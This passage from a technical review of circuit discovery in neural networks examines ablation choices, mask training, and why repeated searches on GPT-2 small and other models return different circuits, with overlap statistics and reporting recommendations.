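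The commenter proposes testing the circuit with random subsets of the outside nodes removed. If those nodes are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of them are missing. In the example, the average KL divergence of 0.27 shows that the circuit is incomplete, and training against this average would push the four nodes into the circuit. Hard concrete masks are also random, but they don't provide the same check. Once a node's logit is strongly negative, the node is off in almost every run, so training rarely tests the circuit with only some of the removed nodes restored.

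Random removal may also make frozen normalisation unnecessary, as the commenter claims. This is likely because the outside nodes left in each run keep the vectors close to their normal size.

A stricter version uses a second optimisation, called an adversary, to search for the most damaging subset. Here it would remove the nodes that contribute 3 and 2, and the circuit would then give the wrong answer. With thousands of outside nodes, random subsets could easily miss such a combination.

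But an adversary with too much freedom can also break a good circuit. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each shift the lead by 0.01, up or down at random from one prompt to the next. Removing a random half of them usually changes the lead by about 0.2. An adversary that chooses separately for each prompt can remove the 500 or so that raise the lead, which lowers it by 5. In the commenter's work, the adversary therefore makes one choice for a whole batch of prompts, so it gains little by removing a node that raises the lead on some prompts and lowers it on others.

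Both versions come from parameter decomposition, where researchers switched first to random ablation and later to adversarial ablation. It is unclear how well they would work for circuit masks. They would probably give larger circuits, and the adversarial version would need extra computation at each step to find the damaging subset.

### Replacing nodes with means instead of zeros

Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later thought this might have been a mistake. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuits had about 100 nodes, which seems a lot for such a simple task. They may still have been more faithful than the zero-ablation ones, since zeros usually push a network further from its normal range than means do.

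Mean ablation is not enough by itself, though. Zhang used it throughout, and masks trained on labels still learned to give one class's answer for images of another class. Mean ablation doesn't prevent cancellation either, because errors measured from the mean can add up to zero as easily as errors measured from zero.

### Testing the circuit while the rest of the model runs

Most of these problems arise because researchers study a circuit with the rest of the model switched off. A test that leaves the rest running avoids this, as the bracket predictions did. Zhang used another such test on circuits trained on the vision transformer's own decisions, with normalisation limited as described above.

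For the test, Zhang set 70% of the model's weights to zero without retraining, which harmed some classes much more than others. Zhang then restored some of the zeroed weights that connect nodes within one class's circuit and measured how far that class recovered. Accuracy on the American alligator had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in its circuit brought it back to 92%. Across 100 classes, the same procedure undid 93% of the total damage, measured by the log probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. Restoring weights chosen by their estimated importance for the class, without using a circuit, undid at most 65%.

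This is good evidence that each class depends on weights in its circuit. All the nodes remain active during the test, so a mask can't pass just because its deletions cancel out. Zhang also learned the circuits before damaging the model, so the masks could not adapt to the damage.

But the circuits are too large for a person to read as explanations. The average one contains about 15% of the nodes, or 11,000, and each test restored about 3 million weights. The test locates the important weights but doesn't show what each node does. A node could help its class recover and still have a different role in the masked network than in the intact model, as some of Drori's nodes did. A researcher can check for this by comparing each node's values in the circuit and in the intact model on the same inputs, as Drori did. This is practical for a circuit with 30 nodes, but much harder for one with 11,000.

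## When repeated runs return different circuits

Two runs of mask training with identical settings can return different circuits because the starting logits, the order of the prompts and, in most methods, the masks themselves depend on random numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. The circuits had nearly the same sparsity and KL divergence across seeds but differed in which edges they kept. For most of the 66 pairs of circuits, the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number found in either, was between 0.5 and 0.7.

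If two circuits of equal size have an IoU of $J$, each shares a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of its edges with the other, so these circuits shared about 67% to 82% of their edges. On IOI, the target sparsity of 97.5% leaves about 812 edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of only 0.013. The runs therefore agree far more than random circuits would, but each circuit still has roughly 140 to 270 edges that another lacks. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant.

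In the CodeLlama-13B case study, the instruction circuit and the few-shot circuit had an IoU of 0.35, which is lower than the overlap between seeds on GPT-2 small. The two prompt styles may therefore use partly different edges, but the low overlap could also come from seed variation if seeds differ more on the larger model.

### Penalising overlap with an earlier circuit

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used DiscoGP with masks on edges only, so their subgraphs are sheaves, which have to do the task with everything else set to zero. After finding one sheaf $R$, they trained a new mask with an extra penalty on the edges of $R$:

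$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(\phi_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model and $\sigma(\phi_e)$ is the probability that edge $e$ is on. They add this to DiscoGP's three other terms with a weight $\lambda_o$. The size penalty already charges $\lambda_s/|E|$ for each edge, so an edge from the earlier sheaf now costs $(\lambda_s+\lambda_o)/|E|$. Training reuses it only if no cheaper edge can do the same job.

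On IOI, this gave two sheaves that look equally good:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

They share 96 edges, for an IoU of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share

$$\frac{1158\times1289}{32{,}491} \approx 46$$

edges, for an IoU of 1.9%. Chen and colleagues call the observed overlap close to chance, but it is twice what chance would give, and random variation in the count would be only about 6 or 7 edges. The pair also seems to be the least similar one they found. When they changed only the seed and left out the penalty, a pair of IOI sheaves shared 292 edges, about 11 times the number expected by chance, with an IoU of 18.5%.

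Other tasks gave similar results. On seven sets of grammar prompts and the docstring task, the IoU was 5% to 11% with the penalty and 20% to 26% without it. The second sheaf was sometimes worse than the first. On one grammar task, its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 98.0% for the first.

Sheaves A and B overlap more when compared by components, with an IoU of 64.2%. But each keeps about 70% of the model's components, and two random selections of that size would have an IoU of 54%. The high overlap is therefore weak evidence that the sheaves work in the same way.

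### Twenty runs and a core of 11 edges

Chen and colleagues next ran the IOI search 20 times, with and without the overlap penalty. The last row of the table gives the number of distinct edges that 20 random circuits of the same average size would contain.

| | New seeds only | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per sheaf | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 sheaves | 20 | 11 |
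| Edges in at least one sheaf | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in at least one, by chance | About 15,000 | About 14,300 |

They conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core. But counting only the edges that appear in all 20 sheaves is a strict test. Suppose the task relies on 100 edges and each run independently finds each edge with probability 0.9. On average, only $100\times0.9^{20}$, or about 12, would be found in all 20 runs. A common core of 11 edges is therefore compatible with a much larger set of edges that each appear in nearly every run.

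The last two rows also show that the 20 sheaves share more edges than random circuits would, even with the penalty. They contain only about half as many distinct edges, and an edge found at least once appears in 2.5 of the sheaves on average, compared with 1.3 by chance.

The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Its 20 IOI sheaves with the penalty shared 39 of 11,470 edges, although they were larger and averaged only 80% accuracy.

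### A sheaf with three edges

The 11 common edges did the IOI task by themselves with an accuracy above 90%. Chen and colleagues then tried every smaller combination of them and found a sheaf of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. The edges form a single path:

- from the input to the first MLP
- from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10
- from that head to the output

The choice of head is surprising because when Wang and colleagues studied the IOI task by hand, they found that this head mostly attends to the correct name and lowers its score.

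Zero ablation probably explains this, although Chen and colleagues don't discuss it. The sheaf has no edges into the head's query and key inputs, so these are the same at every position and the head attends equally to every token. On the mango prompt, its average therefore includes "Kristi" twice and "Juana" once. A head that suppresses the names it reads would lower "Kristi" more, which leaves "Juana" ahead. If so, the sheaf gets the right answer from a head that makes the right answer less likely in the intact model. A prompt that mentions both names twice before the blank would test this, since the sheaf should then lose most of its preference.

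Chen and colleagues also deleted these three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges deleted | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to MLP | 99.9% |
| MLP to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is necessary, but removing any two makes the model worse than guessing. The paper describes the single deletions as leaving the three-edge sheaf's performance unchanged, but the table shows the full model's performance. In the sheaf alone, deleting any edge would leave no path from the prompt to the output.

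The results in the table are also hard to explain. Deleting any one of the three edges already cuts the path through them, so losing that path can't be why a second deletion is so harmful. The edges must also matter through their connections to the rest of the model, and it is surprising that cutting just the head's output edge and one of its inputs does so much damage. Someone should repeat the experiment with means or interchange values instead of zeros.

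To test whether the three edges are indispensable together, Chen and colleagues banned all of them and searched again. On the usual mixture of IOI prompts, DiscoGP couldn't find a sheaf with accuracy above 80%. But it found small, accurate sheaves after they split the prompts by the order of the names. They conclude that the three edges look indispensable only because the task mixes two kinds of prompt.

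But splitting also makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in prompts like the mango example, and always the second name in the other half, so a sheaf trained on one half can succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Running each sheaf on the other half would show whether it uses this shortcut. If it does, the result doesn't show that the model can do the original task without the three edges.

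### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model should have many circuits for the same task. Suppose "Juana" leads by 3 in the full model. If one pair of edges adds 2 and 1 to its lead and another pair adds 1.6 and 1.3, the two pairs give nearly the same result even though they share no edges. A model with thousands of edges should have many such coincidences.

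The argument has three steps.

1. Treat the effect of a circuit on the final scores as a sum, with each edge $e$ adding a fixed contribution $\mathbf J_e(x)$ on prompt $x$.
2. Compare the number of circuits with the number of distinguishable outputs. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ ways to choose $s$ of $E$ edges. If no edge changes any score by more than $B$, dividing the possible outputs into cells of width $\delta$ gives at most

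$$K = \left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

   cells, where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of scores recorded for each. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must share a cell, so their scores differ by at most $\delta$. With enough circuits per cell, some of those sharing one must also have few edges in common.
3. Use the model's margin, which is the lead of its top answer over the next. If a circuit changes every score by less than half the margin, the top answer stays the same.

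The second step weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows. GPT-2 small has about $10^{1937}$ circuits with 1,000 edges. If no edge can change a score by more than one cell width and a researcher records only the gap between the two names, the circuits outnumber the cells for up to about 590 prompts. If the researcher records scores for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the cells outnumber the circuits even with a single prompt. The proof counts only the outputs of the 156 heads and MLPs, so it works for up to about 20 prompts. Beyond these limits, counting no longer guarantees similar circuits, though they may still exist because an edge usually has related effects on similar prompts.

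The gap between the second and third steps is larger. Two circuits in the same cell resemble each other, but they don't have to resemble the model, and both could fail at the task. Chen and colleagues assume that the circuits' scores stay close to the model's. Their main theorem also assumes that two suitable sets of edges exist, so it shows that such sets would give two faithful circuits, not that every model has them.

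The sum in the first step is also doubtful for a real search. A linear approximation works best for small changes, but these circuits remove about 97% of the edges. The proof also leaves out normalisation, which can strongly amplify the remaining signals. The theory is best read as explaining why a loose criterion, such as accuracy on a few hundred prompts, could allow many circuits.

### Listing every circuit in a small network

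Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoid the randomness of training by testing every possible circuit, which is feasible only in tiny networks. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes an exclusive OR. They ran each of its circuits on its own, with all other nodes and edges removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

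They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average. The median number of combinations of a circuit and an interpretation rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training the same network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

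A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

This shows that many solutions can exist even when the search isn't faulty. But some of the 85 circuits may differ only by edges that do nothing, because the count can include circuits with removable parts. The test also accepts any circuit that gives the right answers when the removed parts receive no normal input, so it can't show how many of the circuits describe what the intact network does.

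Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps someone control it. A claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour needs stricter criteria. They don't think choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because two quite different circuits may differ in size by only one node.

### Redundancy, a loose objective or an artefact

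Repeated searches of a language model can return different circuits for three plausible reasons. The model may contain several mechanisms for the task, the loss may leave many edges undetermined, or some subgraphs may perform the task only when the rest of the model is ablated.

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model has several mechanisms, and say the sheaves are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their complement results cast doubt on this. The complement of sheaf A contains 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 edges, along with almost everything else in the model. If B were an independent mechanism, the complement should still do the task, but its accuracy is 46.2%. So either the 96 shared edges include something both sheaves depend on, or B works only when the rest of the model is off. Deleting just those 96 edges from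 the full model would help distinguish the two.

The three-edge results make a shared bottleneck more likely. All 20 sheaves found with the overlap penalty contain these edges, and deleting them is enough to break the model. The sheaves may therefore share their most important edges and differ mainly in the others. IoU can't show this because it counts every edge equally. If three edges reach 86.7%, the other 900 or so in a typical sheaf add only about 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges may be partly noise.

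There is good evidence that a loose loss also makes circuits vary between runs. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different seeds, first with the KL divergence and then with DiscoGP's cross-entropy, using interchange ablation both times. The lowest IoU between any two circuits was 0.340 with KL and 0.064 with cross-entropy, and on the docstring task it was 0.344 and 0.109. The model was the same each time, so its redundancy can't explain the difference. KL constrains the whole output distribution, which leaves fewer interchangeable edges.

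The choice of ablation also affects how much the circuits overlap between runs. ACDC has no random seed, but it must test the heads within a layer in some order. Chen and colleagues varied this order at a fixed threshold. With interchange ablation, 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one run appeared in every run, or 29%. With zero ablation, 302 of 6,951 did, or 4%. The zero-ablation circuits were about six times as large, which should have increased the overlap expected by chance.

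The table compares the mask results on IOI.

| Search | Ablation | Loss | IoU | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues | Interchange | KL | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.013 |
| Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues | Interchange | KL | 0.340 (lowest pair) | 0.008 |
| Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues | Interchange | Cross-entropy | 0.064 (lowest pair) | 0.005 |
| DiscoGP, new seed | Zero | Cross-entropy | 0.185 (one pair) | 0.015 |
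| DiscoGP, overlap penalty | Zero | Cross-entropy | 0.041 (one pair) | 0.019 |

Training with cross-entropy gives low overlap even without zero ablation, so zero ablation isn't the only cause. The rows are otherwise hard to compare, because some report the lowest overlap and others the overlap for a single pair of runs, and the circuits differ in size. A controlled test would train the same kind of mask with both losses and both ablations, using the same seeds.

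Real redundancy could still account for part of the disagreement that remains with KL, since GPT-2 small has backup heads. One way to check is to delete the edges unique to each of two circuits from the full model, first separately and then together. If deleting either set alone does little harm but deleting both does a lot, the model probably has two routes to the same result. If deleting both also does little harm, the edges were probably noise.

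### New prompts also change the circuit

So far, the prompts have stayed the same while the search varied. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so, like any estimate, it should come with a measure of uncertainty. They studied EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new versions of each dataset by sampling its prompts with replacement, then repeated the whole search on each version.

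The circuits varied substantially. The gradient approximation is only one cause. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the exact effect of ablating each edge also varied widely between prompts. Averaging over prompts and then applying a threshold can turn small changes in the scores into large changes in the circuit.

A more accurate score reduces part of this problem. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient over several steps by the total change in an edge's signal. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the signal during that step. Suppose a signal rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 and CEAP gives 1.8, which is closer to the real effect because most of the change happened where the gradient was larger. Across separate samples of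 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, with similar faithfulness.

Better scores didn't remove the differences between wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Noise in the scores can't easily explain this pattern, because noise would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

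Researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

Weight-sparse transformers didn't clearly solve the problem. In the models that Gao and colleagues trained, the overlap between circuits for different templates increased as the weights became sparser, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks increased by a comparable amount. The sparser models may have just reused more of their parts across tasks.

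Neither study tested learned masks, but a mask also depends on a finite set of prompts, so it probably has some of the same variation. With a few hundred training prompts, a new sample of prompts could change the circuit as much as a new seed does.

### Reporting more than one run

A single run can't show which edges would appear again in another run. On GPT-2 small, 12 runs of Edge Pruning take about nine hours on one GPU, so repeating the search is practical. Researchers should report the range of KL divergences and the pairwise IoUs, along with the IoU expected for random circuits of the same size. Some of the runs should use resampled prompts, as Méloux and colleagues recommend for circuit discovery in general. On a model as large as CodeLlama-13B, even two or three seeds would be more informative than one.

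Reporting how often each edge appears is also useful. The common core excludes both an edge found in 11 of 12 runs and one found in only 2, although the first is much more likely to matter. A researcher can interpret the most frequent edges first and test them as a separate circuit. If this smaller circuit is nearly as faithful as the full ones, the edges that vary may not need an explanation. If it is much less faithful, the varying edges probably include alternatives that do the same job, and averaging over runs has removed all of them.

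When a dataset mixes several templates, searching for a circuit on each one separately can show whether the model handles them differently. Researchers should then test each circuit on the other templates, because a simpler rule may be enough for a narrower set of prompts. For IOI, they could instead split the prompts by wording and keep both name orders in every group, so that copying the name in a fixed position would be right only half the time.
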